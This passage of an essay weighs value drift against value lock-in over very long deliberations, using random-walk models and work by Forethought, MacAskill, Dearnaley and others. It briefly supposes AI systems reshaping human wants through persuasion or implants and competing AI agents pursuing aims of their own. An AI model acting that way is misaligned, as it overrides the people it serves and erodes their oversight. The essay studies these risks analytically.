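Storing the values accurately is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of flipping each year, and a machine compares the copies annually and corrects any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the majority for a given digit will be wrong about once in 3,400 years. With 31 copies, a file of a trillion digits has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of acquiring any error in a million years. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that no single fire or meteor could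 destroy them all.

A written charter would still leave many questions open. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. Forethought proposes storing whole minds, either emulations of the founders or AI systems that have studied the founders' views in detail. When a difficult case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of such a mind, explain the situation and ask for its judgment.

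Perfect storage doesn't prevent drift, however, because a mind that does anything useful has to learn. If its values are spread through the same concepts and habits that learning changes, they may change too. Forethought suggests returning AI systems frequently to an earlier, well-tested state. In the random-walk model with yearly pushes of one unit, values that are reset every ten years typically get only about three units away before each reset.

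The institution could also put each decision to many copies that had learned about it in different ways. If each of 101 copies has an independent 60% chance of judging correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if an argument misleads each copy 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong just as often. To check for this, the institution could show less informed copies a faithful summary of the new reasoning and see whether they reject it. Like the proposal to let the first Armstrong judge the last, this check would block some moral learning. Forethought acknowledges that its methods would suppress change from reflection as well as change that hardly anyone would want.

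An institution that feared drift enough could avoid all arguments that might change its values. Forethought notes that even incoherent values might survive if the institution prevented progress in philosophy. The institution would then have ossified by design, because its values would last only as long as nobody could examine them.

The claim that all this could work for millions of years has several conditions:

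- AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.
- Their builders can give them the intended values. Forethought thinks this would be easier than the usual alignment problem, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution wouldn't have to compete with less careful developers.
- Most of the world's powers agree to the institution, and it has no serious rivals and wants to keep it that way.

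Forethought is confident about storage and defence but less confident about the AI systems' values, since it can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. It is most confident about periods of millions of years on Earth, because the institution could survive that long even if it gave up all further progress. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel and might bring the institution into contact with aliens. Setting aliens aside, Forethought thinks such stability is more likely than not to be possible.

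There is little direct historical evidence either way. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, but it fell to foreign armies, which an institution without rivals wouldn't face. Forethought also cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Ending aging would apparently do little to prolong a regime that still had enemies and disloyal officials.

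### Whether real minds have values to fix

The chess robot has a single goal, written down in one place. Humans have no such goal, and AI systems produced by training may not either. The coding agents that Saebo and colleagues tested, for instance, held some values firmly and gave up others under pressure. Bostrom observes that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, and that those goals can be inconsistent. A woman torn between her career and her parents has no single standard for judging a proposed change to her values, so she might accept it at work and reject it at her parents' home.

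This is a good objection to the idea that such a mind must protect its current values, but it is less reassuring as a prediction. If the woman could edit herself, she might, during an exciting week at work, remove her wish to look after her parents. The part of her that would have objected would then be gone. A mind without a fixed goal could accidentally acquire one in this way, and the goal-preservation argument would then apply to it in full.

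Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable. People have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have no view on, so they have to form new values or refine old ones. Someone who thinks honesty means not saying false things may later decide it also rules out misleading people with true statements. People also choose experiences they know will change them in ways they can't foresee, such as moving to a very different culture. And they work to appreciate things whose worth they can only partly see, such as difficult music.

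Ammann is probably right that, as people are now, even their deeper values can change. One could say that a person who learns to love difficult music always wanted pleasure and has found a new source of it, though she objects that one can always invent a deeper value to explain any change. But the fact that values can change doesn't show that people couldn't stop them from changing, and Armstrong expected people to fix their values precisely because they are malleable. Ammann's argument does suggest that fixing them would have serious drawbacks. A mind with fixed values would still meet new situations, and would have to apply old values that may not fit them or avoid the situations, as Forethought's most cautious institution would.

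In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson notes that individuals dread mind control and communities resist changing even their units of measurement, yet communities let their deepest values change freely by copying whoever has prestige. In his lifetime he has seen large changes in attitudes to marriage, religion, patriotism and raising children, with nobody in charge of choosing them or checking the results. He regards this as dangerous drift because he suspects that most possible cultures work badly.

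Hanson accepts the standard theory that rational agents change their beliefs but not their values, so he needs some constant value to explain why people go along with new norms. He suggests that they may want their associates to respect them. If so, fixing individuals' values wouldn't fix their culture's. Everyone could keep the same desire for respect for ten thousand years while the behaviour that earned it changed completely. A culture could also change as new generations replaced old ones, even if all its members guarded their values.

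Competition could also undermine stable values by favoring agents whose values allow their successors to change. An agent that wants to preserve its values has to check every copy and successor before trusting it with power, while a less careful agent can expand sooner. Several empires lost control of their colonies, but the colonies became powerful and kept much of the parent culture. If careless agents started with the same resources as careful ones but grew just 1% faster each year, they would have about 21,000 times as much after a thousand years.

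Careful agents might avoid this by growing as fast as their rivals and pursuing their own values later. But they would then have to keep their values through a long period of rapid redesign, which is what checking was meant to ensure. They could also agree to stop competing, or one group could become strong enough to suppress the rest. Forethought's institution depends on such an outcome, so competition is mainly a reason to doubt that anyone could set up the institution, not that it would last once set up.

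### Keeping a way back

A person can choose stability and still keep the power to reconsider. A woman who is tired of arguing with herself about her faith might resolve to leave the question alone for ten years and then look at it again. If she instead deleted her ability to doubt, no later discovery could lead her to reconsider. The Russian's arrangement is somewhere in between, because his wife can still agree to revoke the document, although she has promised to refuse if he asks. If the document still requires her consent after she dies, nobody can revoke it, however good the reason.

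To stay open to correction, though, a mind needs more than the power to edit its values. It also has to keep accepting some reasons as grounds for revising even its deepest values. A mind that fixes its values but keeps the ability to change them will use that ability only if the fixed values give it a reason to. The chess robot could add checkers to its goals at any time, but it never will, because its goals give it no reason to.

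Forethought allows for this when it suggests that an institution might do well to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But it defines lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how the long-term future will turn out. Forethought acknowledges that this definition doesn't distinguish people who rashly fix their current best guess from a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind but still could. The thoughtful society's values could be an example of warranted stability.

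The difference may be hard to see at the time, because an institution could gradually become permanent. Its founders might protect its values for a few decades, and their successors might extend the protection to a few centuries once the technology improved. Nobody would have to decide to fix the values for good. The people approving each extension would have grown up with values that earlier protections had shielded from challenge.

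## Which is worse in a very long deliberation

Suppose the founders of a ten-thousand-year deliberation have to choose between locking in its values at the start and letting them change. Locking them in would preserve any errors they already contain, while letting them change could make them better or worse. Which choice is worse depends partly on what the founders would count as a mistake.

### Standards of error

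One standard is moral truth. A moral realist believes that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, so slave owners were wrong even where nearly all their neighbours approved. By this standard, the founders' values have no special authority. Ossification is a disaster if the founders are badly wrong, and any change that brings the values closer to the truth is an improvement, even if it happens by accident.

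Another standard is what the founders would endorse after careful reflection, as in idealizing subjectivism. Their present values matter much more under this standard, because the reflection starts from them. The founders can lose everything they care about through drift, whereas with ossification they lose only the improvements they would have made on reflection. After a few centuries of drift, there may also be nobody left who would object.

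This standard has to refer to the founders rather than to whoever is alive at the time. People who compare their values only with those of the year before may never see enough change to object, even after their values have moved far from the founders'.

People can also judge a change in values by whether the process behind it was fair, for example whether everyone affected had a say and heard honest arguments. By this standard, freezing values wrongs everyone who comes later, open discussion wrongs nobody wherever it leads, and propaganda is wrong even if it spreads better values.

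In a February 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill accepted a comparison between a long deliberation and the founding of a country, where people may agree on how to run a constitutional convention before they agree on any laws. He pointed to the American convention of 1787, which settled on procedures that left room for debate and experiment. But no women or enslaved people took part. To call that unfair, we need a view about whose interests count, which is one of the questions a long deliberation is supposed to answer.

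### A worked comparison

The random-walk model can compare the two choices if error is a distance from the right values, whether moral truth or the founders' own reflection determines them. Suppose the right values are at zero on a line, the founders' values are ten units away, and random yearly pushes have a standard deviation of one unit. The loss in any year is the square of the distance from the right values, so being ten units away is a hundred times as bad as being one unit away.

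Freezing the values gives a loss of 100 every year for ever. If they drift with no correction, the starting error still contributes 100 on average, and the pushes add one more each year, so the average loss after t years is 100 + t. If the deliberation also removes a share k of its remaining error each year, the average loss settles at

1 / (k(2 − k))

| What happens to the values | Average loss after 100 years | Average loss after 10,000 years |
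|---|---|---|
| They stay frozen | 100 | 100 |
| They drift with no correction | 200 | 10,100 |
| They drift, with 0.1% correction a year | 173 | 500 |
| They drift, with 0.5% correction a year | 100 | 100 |
| They drift, with 1% correction a year | 57 | 50 |
| They drift, with 10% correction a year | 5 | 5 |

Aimless drift never beats freezing on average. After a century, 48% of drifting minds are, by luck, closer to the right values than when they started, but the unlucky ones lose more than the lucky ones gain. After ten thousand years, only 8% are closer than when they started.

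Letting values change, with correction, does better than freezing them if the correction rate is above about 0.5% a year. At that rate, a mistake shrinks by half in about 140 years. Surveys of human attitudes offer little evidence for or against the guess many people would make, that a serious deliberation could correct mistakes this fast, because the surveys measure how much people change and not whether they improve.

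The break-even rate also depends heavily on how wrong the founders were to begin with:

| Starting error | Loss if frozen | Correction needed each year to do as well as freezing | Time to halve a mistake at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 4 | 13% | 5 years |
| 5 units | 25 | 2% | 34 years |
| 10 units | 100 | 0.5% | 138 years |
| 30 units | 900 | 0.06% | About 1,250 years |

Whether ossification or drift is worse depends on the standard used to judge values. The founders' values might be two units from what they would endorse on reflection but thirty units from the moral truth. With a correction rate of 1% towards the right values in either case, the founders should freeze their values if they care about their own reflective judgement and leave them open if they care about moral truth.

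The correction also has to aim at roughly the right values. If it pulls the values back towards the founders' starting point, the loss settles at about 150, which is worse than freezing because the noise is added to the original error. Even at a rate of 1%, correction loses its advantage over freezing if it aims at a point more than about seven units from the right values. A steady bias of 0.07 units a year has the same effect, and it would be very hard to notice among random pushes of one unit.

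### When only a small region is acceptable

If we use squared distance, we assume that values a hundred units away are a hundred times as bad as values ten units away. But ten units may already be far enough to lose nearly everything that matters, in which case the founders have much less to lose by letting their values move.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. One reason is that a single moral mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future. For example, a society might be rich, peaceful and free, but treat billions of conscious digital minds as property. Like most people in slave-owning societies, its members might see nothing wrong with this.

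Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by treating the value of a future as the product of several scores between zero and one. With five scores picked at random, the average score is one half, but the average value of a future is only about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as that.

Good futures come out rare mostly because the scores are multiplied. If they were added instead, a terrible score for one thing could lower a future's total by no more than a fifth of the maximum, and good futures would be common. Multiplying seems right for some things, since a high score for happiness is worth little if there is nobody to be happy, but it's less obvious that a society with no beauty would be worthless.

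If the acceptable region is small and the founders start outside it, freezing their values guarantees failure, but drift might succeed. Suppose only values within one unit of the right ones are acceptable, and the founders' values start ten units away. A random walk on a line has a better than 90% chance of entering the region at some point in ten thousand years.

However, the mind probably won't stay in the region of right values. At the end of the ten thousand years, the chance that its values are in that region is only about 0.8%. To benefit from its luck, the mind would have to recognise the right values and stop there. But a mind that could do that would already be able to tell better values from worse ones, so it wouldn't need to rely on drift.

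The search also gets much harder if values can vary in many ways at once. Suppose the region is a ball, the founders start ten times as far from its centre as its edge is, and each push is small compared with the ball. In three or more dimensions, the chance that an unbiased random walk ever reaches the ball is

(1/10)^(number of dimensions − 2)

| Dimensions | Chance of ever reaching the acceptable region |
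|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Certain, though it may take extremely long |
| 3 | 1 in 10 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |

Running separate deliberations helps in the easier cases. In three dimensions, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty independent deliberations succeeds. In ten dimensions, running twenty would make almost no difference.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that a narrow target can still be easy to hit if someone aims at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers design them. An engineer can improve the wing and then the engine, whereas a random process has to get everything right at the same time. The comparison is encouraging only if people can test their values about as well as engineers can test a wing. Values may be harder to test, because a society with bad ones may prosper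 for centuries instead of failing visibly as a bad aeroplane does.

Freezing may also be less bad than it seems, because a future can miss the acceptable region and still be worth something. If frozen values would achieve 10% of what is possible, and drift has a one-in-a-hundred chance of achieving all of it and otherwise achieves nothing, freezing is ten times better on average. Drift could also be worse than achieving nothing, for instance if it led to values that favoured cruelty. The search argument therefore gives the founders a good reason to look for better values, but little reason to let their values drift.

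### Williams's dilemma about immortality

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice for a single person in his 1973 essay on immortality. The essay discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has been 42 years old for three hundred years because she took an elixir. She has become bored and cold, and she eventually refuses to take more of the elixir.

Williams argued that if an immortal woman's character stays the same, she will eventually run out of experiences that could interest her. If her character keeps changing, she may avoid boredom, but then she has to ask why she should want the later life, since it might belong to someone who shares none of the aims that made her want to go on living. These two cases resemble ossification and drift, respectively.

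Boredom and mistaken values are separate problems, and boredom seems easier to avoid. Music and friendship can stay enjoyable through much repetition, and the designers of a software mind might be able to leave boredom out. A contented mind could then hold the same mistaken values for ten thousand years. Boredom might even have been useful if it had led the mind to look for something new.

Kathy Behrendt finds another problem that Williams mentions in his essay but doesn't pursue. A very long-lived person may become alienated because the world changes in ways she doesn't want. Suppose a woman loves her native language and never tires of it. In time the last person she can speak it with dies, and the young people around her see no great loss.

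Behrendt connects this to older people's habit of remarking that things are getting worse, and thinks these complaints deserve more serious attention. Others tend to dismiss them because the changes often do little harm to the complainer's well-being or freedom. But when a society's values may be drifting, a person who hasn't moved with everyone else is well placed to notice. She might equally be the one who has ossified, and others can't tell which from the complaint, but it gives them a reason to check.

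Williams concluded that it's better to die before either problem sets in. The equivalent for a deliberation is to finish, and the worked example gives this some support. With a correction rate of 1%, the average loss falls from 100 to 51 in the first two hundred years and never gets much below 50. The remaining 9,800 years bring almost no further improvement unless circumstances change or new questions come up. But stopping makes permanent whatever values chance has produced by that day, and there's about a one-in-six chance that they are further from the right ones than the founders' were.

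### The case that drift is worse

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who writes about alignment, considers both dangers. He thinks it would obviously be a bad idea to freeze the values of the early twenty-first century, which haven't caught up even with current conditions. He expects they would eventually break down as technology changed. But most of his argument is about drift, and he puts the chance of a disaster of this kind at roughly 50%.

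Dearnaley imagines that people succeed in building superintelligent AI that wants whatever humans want. The AI could also change what humans want, through persuasion, drugs, brain implants or genetic engineering. He compares this to a self-driving car programmed to go wherever a weather vane on its bonnet points. The car's own movement affects the vane, so the car could end up almost anywhere.

At each step, most people might approve of the next change after thinking about it, yet the changes could eventually produce a society that we would reject even if we understood it completely. Dearnaley means a society that has lost, one piece at a time, everything that makes human life worthwhile, not just one that would seem strange to us, as ours would to a medieval peasant.

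Deliberate manipulation makes drift worse. If a mind changes its values in response to arguments, whoever supplies the arguments can steer it, and a manipulator will push in the same direction every year. In the worked example, a steady push of a twentieth of a unit a year adds roughly 250,000 to the loss after ten thousand years, while random drift adds only 10,000. Frozen values are immune to manipulation, which is why Armstrong expected people to freeze theirs.

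Drift may also end in ossification. Dearnaley expects that a random walk through possible values would sooner or later lock in at some arbitrary attractor. If the founders' values drift for a thousand years and then harden, the average loss is 1,100 from then on, compared with 100 if the founders had frozen them at the start. Learning ends either way, but drifting first leaves the values worse on average. That seems the best argument for freezing early if the only alternative is aimless drift.

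One response to Dearnaley is that a superintelligent AI would foresee the problem and, if it cared about our interests, wouldn't follow every new wish while the future became worthless. Dearnaley replied that people wouldn't want an AI to serve outdated values, just as customers wouldn't want a company to keep making products that were in style fifty years ago. He's probably right that people would object. But an AI that did whatever its latest users wanted would be bad at protecting any values, so its builders would have to decide in advance how far it should resist new wishes.

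Another reply is that the founders' values may be as arbitrary as the attractor. If the founders got their values through early luck, those values might be no closer to the truth than a random set, and replacing them with another random set would make things no worse on average. This reply fails if the standard is what the founders would endorse, because their own values are much closer to that than random ones are. Even if the standard is moral truth, the reply is hard to accept fully, because most people are more confident that pain is bad than they are of any theory that implies their values are random.

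Dearnaley would worry less if humanity were spreading to other stars while its values changed, because different groups would drift in different directions and anything he would miss would probably survive in some of them. But he expects people to be able to change themselves much faster than they can settle other star systems.

### The case that ossification is worse

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that we know too little about the best future to aim directly at it. People in every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society would be like, and later generations have found their mistakes obvious. He sees no reason to think we are different. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, summarises the point by saying that locking in our best guesses now could make errors permanent before anyone can see them.

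Instead, MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can find its way to an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to lost adventurers, who may not know where they should end up but can still see the sense in climbing to higher ground. A teenager with no idea what to do in life can also benefit from an education that leaves many careers open.

MacAskill's position doesn't depend on optimism about where reflection leads. In the interview, he said he was very uncertain whether people's values would converge if they reflected well. Large numbers of people might agree, or all eight billion might end up with different views. People can also reason well from bad intuitions and reach bad conclusions, or accept an argument and then do nothing about it. In the worked example's terms, MacAskill thinks the starting error is probably large but doesn't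 claim to know the correction rate. A large starting error makes it easier for changing values to turn out better than freezing them, but doesn't guarantee that result.

A mind that leaves its values open can still fix them later, but a decision to fix them is much harder to undo. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, describes how a religious believer with the power to edit his own mind might make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could change it. He might also make himself want to obey a particular teacher, and want never to lose that desire. If he also lived for ever, nobody with other views would replace him.

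Ossification is also difficult to see from within. A mind can detect drift by looking at its old records and finding that it used to care about different things. If it has ossified, it will find the same values throughout, and may take a thousand years of agreement as a sign that it was right. If it hears a good argument against those values, it will probably think the argument is bad.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because a drifted mind judges the change by its new values and will usually think it learned something. Both the ossified mind and the drifted one need outside help to find their mistakes, though the drifted one at least has a reason to ask for it.

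Some people think the choice is less stark, because a mind could freeze its ultimate ends and keep learning how to achieve them. For example, a man might care about the happiness of all people but believe that members of another race aren't fully human. When he gets to know some of them, he drops the belief and starts caring about their happiness too. His ultimate value hasn't changed, so freezing it wouldn't have stopped him from becoming a better person. A critic of Dearnaley argued for freezing ultimate ends in this way as soon as superintelligent AI exists.

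Much moral progress may have been like this. But Dearnaley doubts that people can separate their ultimate ends from everything else they care about, and this seems to be the main difficulty with the proposal. A woman may not know whether she values honesty for its own sake or because it helps people trust one another. If she wrongly freezes it as an ultimate end, she will insist on telling a painful truth even when it destroys trust and helps nobody. And if the man had cared only about the happiness of his own race, meeting people of other races might have taught him a lot about them without giving him any reason to change.

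Robin Hanson thinks MacAskill overstates how long lock-in could last. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so its values might not last for ever. That competition would come too late to matter to anyone planning for ten thousand years. Hanson's more pressing concern is with MacAskill's aim of stopping any one culture from entrenching itself. He points out that this would take a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values, and such a power could entrench values of its own.

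MacAskill also recognises why people might feel it's reckless not to lock in their values. If you care about democracy, you won't want to leave open the possibility of a fascist takeover in five hundred years. But a fascist could use the same argument to lock in fascism. The argument appeals to people whether their values are good or bad, so finding it persuasive is no evidence that yours are good enough to lock in.

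### Choosing without knowing the correction rate

The founders probably won't know how well their deliberation corrects its mistakes. Suppose they start ten units from the right values and think that the correction rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% a year. If they leave the values open, the long-run loss will be about 50 or 500, for an average of 275. If they freeze the values, the loss will be 100. They would need to be about 89% sure of the higher rate before it made sense to leave the values open permanently.

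That seems to favour freezing, but the founders could also try an open deliberation for fifty years and then decide. Suppose they can tell by then which rate is right. If it's 1%, they carry on, and the loss settles at about 50. If it's 0.1%, they freeze the values where they are, at an average loss of 138. The long-run average is 94, slightly better than freezing at the start. If they have kept a record of their original values and can return to them, the loss in the 0.1% case is only 100, and the average falls to 75.

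A trial is therefore better than either freezing at once or staying open whatever happens, because the founders keep the gains from correction and avoid most of the losses from drift. MacAskill recommends something similar for some large decisions. He calls a commitment that keeps later choices open a "lock-out", and suggests, for example, that nobody should settle other star systems before 2100, because what the first settlers did might be hard to reverse.

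But the founders can't measure the correction rate directly, because that would require knowing the right values. They could look for indirect signs, such as whether mistakes planted in the deliberation's arguments are caught. After fifty years, they would also be judging those signs with values that had been drifting throughout, and they might no longer want to go back.

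## Ways to keep a long deliberation open to correction

The founders of a long deliberation could build in safeguards at the start instead of relying on their own later judgement. Most proposed safeguards work mainly against either drift or ossification, and several make the other failure more likely.

### Running many copies

One participant in the 2019 exchange with Armstrong suggested running many copies of yourself, with slightly different starting conditions, for anything from a week to ten thousand years. Before reading their conclusions, you would check how closely the copies agreed. Close agreement would be a reason to worry less about the answer.

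Comparing the values of several copies of a reasoner after short and long runs is a good way to detect random drift. If the copies end up further apart the longer they run, nothing is pulling their values back. But the spread doesn't reveal a bias that all the copies share, because a shared bias shifts their average without changing the spread. That bias would make the average differ between short and long runs, but so would learning.

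Copies of a reasoner whose values have ossified would agree even more closely. Suppose a woman from a fishing village where nobody wondered whether fish feel pain runs a hundred copies of herself to work out what people owe to animals, and 97 of them conclude that fishing is harmless. The copies started in different moods and read different books, so she learns that her conclusion doesn't depend on those things. But they all began with the same assumption about fish, so she can't infer from their agreement that fishing is harmless. If she also discards the three dissenters as failed runs, she may lose the only copies that noticed the mistake.

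Tests of AI judges show how much a shared bias can weaken agreement as evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts the number of judges n, and the average correlation r between their errors, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

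The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. A thousand similar judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong, meaning they differed from the most common answer among 100 people. If the errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about once in ten thousand times.

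Copies of one mind would probably share more errors than nine different models do. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) sampled 50 answers at a time to the same difficult science or mathematics question. In one set of results on the science questions, the answers largely agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect.

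More varied copies would make agreement more informative. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the panels that mixed leading commercial models with freely downloadable ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes. Choosing better reasoners may not help in the same way, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The woman could add copies altered to remember growing up inland among vegetarians. But the more the copies differ from her, the less reason she has to treat their verdict as the one she would have reached herself.

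### Limiting how far values can move

The founders could let values change, but only within a set distance of the starting values. In the earlier worked example, the founders' values were ten units from the right ones, and the loss was the square of the distance from the right values. The table shows the long-run loss if a rule blocks any change that would take the values past the limit.

| Limit on movement | Loss if values get as close as possible to the right ones | Average loss if they drift aimlessly | Loss if manipulators push them as far away as possible |
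|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units (frozen) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 units | 64 | 101 | 144 |
| 5 units | 25 | 108 | 225 |
| 10 units | 0 | 133 | 400 |
| 20 units | 0 | 233 | 900 |
| No limit | 0 | Keeps growing | No maximum |

The appeal of a ten-unit limit depends on how wrong their values are, which the founders don't know. Here, aimless drift would produce a loss only a third larger than freezing would, while good reasoning could correct the whole mistake. If their values were thirty units from the right ones, the same limit would leave a loss of at least 400 forever, however good the arguments for going further.

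Limiting value change requires a way to measure it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limits on how far an AI system may change its users' preferences. It compares a person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as an AI that intervenes as little as possible. One limit caps the gap at each step, and another caps the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

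Over a fixed, fairly short period, the second limit prevents large changes from lasting too long. Over millennia, it would eventually forbid any permanent change. If the total allowance is 100 and a woman permanently becomes a tenth of a unit kinder, that tenth counts against the allowance at every step, so after a thousand steps she would have to go back to being less kind.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing the baseline and limits is itself a moral decision. If someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, comparing her with how she would have been without intervention protects those preferences. They also suggest limiting how dissatisfied people are when they look back from the end of the period. This limit is a weak defence against drift, because someone whose values have drifted will usually approve of the result.

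Instead of fixing how far values may move, the founders could rely on meta-values, such as a rule to accept a change only if the argument for it survives the best objections. This allows large improvements, but someone has to decide which objections are best, and that judgement can drift too. Dai has warned that people may ask AI systems to protect them from value drift when they can't effectively distinguish it from philosophical progress.

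The limit's effect depends on who may revise it. If the current members can recentre a five-unit limit on their own values once a century, their values can move 500 units in ten thousand years. If nobody can revise it, the founders have permanently ruled out all values outside it. A compromise is to require two votes, a century apart, for any revision. This would stop a passing fashion or a short campaign of manipulation, but slow drift would pass both votes. Giving a fresh copy of the founders a veto would stop slow drift too, but it would also block some moral progress.

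### Bringing in newcomers and rotating authority

A community whose members never die could still renew itself by gradually reducing the weight of each member's vote. Suppose 25 people join each year with one vote each, and every vote then loses 2.5% of its remaining weight per year. The total weight eventually settles at 1,000 votes, so each year's newcomers hold 2.5% of it, as they would in a mortal community with forty-year careers. A member's vote falls to half its original weight after about 27 years and to 8% after a century, but she can keep arguing indefinitely.

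This prevents a huge group of very old members from outvoting everyone else. Those members may still discourage newcomers, as the star scientists whom Azoulay and colleagues studied seem to have done, though they rarely held formal power over their fields. The community might also have to move senior members to new subjects every few decades. Moving could help the senior members too, as it seems to help scientists who change fields, although those scientists may have been unusually open to begin with.

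Newcomers reduce ossification only if they don't simply get their views from the incumbents. If the incumbents select or train them, the community can replace every member without changing its views. Newcomers also bring in any value drift from the society they grew up in, and giving them a larger share of the votes brings that drift in faster.

A deliberation made up of software minds could bring in stored copies of its founders as newcomers. This would limit drift, but in the worked example, a pull towards the founders' original values did worse than freezing them. Adding minds with different upbringings could do better, though someone would have to choose those upbringings.

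### Keeping disagreement alive

In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of how a group can settle on the wrong answer even though all its members reason sensibly. You can picture a group of doctors choosing between two treatments, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives a thousand patients whichever treatment she thinks is better. She uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs on her own results and those of colleagues she is in contact with. The group succeeds if everyone is using the better treatment after 10,000 rounds.

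Zollman compared a ring, in which each doctor hears from two neighbours, with a wheel, which adds a doctor at the centre who is in contact with all the others, and a group in which everyone hears from everyone. The ring succeeded most often and the fully connected group least often. If the better treatment has a run of bad luck in a fully connected group, all the doctors can abandon it at once. Nobody then collects more results on it, so nobody discovers the mistake. In the ring, the bad news reaches only a few doctors, and others keep testing the better treatment.

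Stubbornness can have the same benefit. In the model, doctors are more stubborn when their starting opinions are based on more imaginary past patients. Suppose two doctors believe that a treatment works 60% of the time, but one bases this on five imaginary patients and the other on 5,000. If 499 of the next thousand real patients recover, the first doctor's estimate falls to 50% and the second's only to 58%. When Zollman made the doctors stubborn enough, the fully connected group became the most successful, because its members had plenty of information but didn't abandon a treatment too soon.

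Combining the two remedies made things worse. Stubborn doctors in a ring received too little evidence to change their minds, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a group needs *transient diversity*, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives properly and then ends.

Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. In 1954, a doctor named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in samples from over a thousand patients, because he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. Zollman thought this widely read result led researchers to abandon, for decades, the correct theory that bacteria cause most ulcers. But researchers who later analysed the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's article concluded that scientists had already abandoned the theory. The case is therefore doubtful evidence that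 too much communication caused the error.

The benefit of sparse communication is also fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) mainly tests an earlier, simpler version of Zollman's model, in which the doctors know that one treatment works half the time. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With a hundred doctors and a treatment that worked 50.1% of the time, the ring always found the right answer and the fully connected group found it in 99.1% of cases. But the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

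Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse communication helps only when a question is hard because the group is small, the data are scarce or the options are nearly equal. Questions about values may well be hard in this sense. But it is odd to withhold evidence when it is already scarce, and they prefer having members keep investigating both options, or requiring stronger evidence before the group rejects either one. All the models they discuss support the need for transient diversity, a period in which members explore different options before agreeing. They also cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members only try to sway the rest, and well-connected groups do better in it. Splitting up a deliberation to avoid premature agreement could therefore make it easier to manipulate.

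Members also need to exchange the right information. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated a debate between the oxygen theory of burning and the older theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Half the agents observed how much gas a burning material took up, and half observed how its mass changed. When the agents shared only what they thought each theory predicted, those watching gas favoured phlogiston and those watching mass favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups settled on oxygen.

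Similarly, moral philosophers could spend centuries refining what each theory implies without affecting which theory anyone supports. But sharing support can also spread an early mistake, as it does among Zollman's doctors. Deliberators could try to keep the benefits of sharing while limiting the spread of mistakes by dividing into groups that talk freely within themselves but only occasionally with each other. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) reports that such networks do much better in a changing environment than networks with only strong links. The best networks had a large central group that received information from much smaller groups through weak links.

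In all these models, trials gradually reveal a true answer. A moral view that nobody holds may similarly stop attracting new arguments, so it makes sense to pay a few members to keep developing it. But moral questions have no equivalent to a count of recovered patients that would show when the disagreement should end. If it never ends, the groups may become entrenched and each pass on its own mistakes.

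### Shielding deliberation from competition

People competing for money, votes or military power have a reason to adopt whatever views help them win. Over time, this could push a society's values in a direction that nobody would have chosen. Christiano proposes to "decouple" deliberation from competition. Each person would have AI systems that earn money and provide protection on their behalf while they take their time deciding what they want. They could then tell the AI systems how to use the resources those systems have gathered.

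Decoupling is less demanding than pausing competition, because a pause would have to stop economic growth as well as war if either could give someone a lasting advantage. But decoupling hands competition over to AI systems, so people need to be able to trust those systems. If the systems that compete best have aims of their own, decoupling makes the problem worse.

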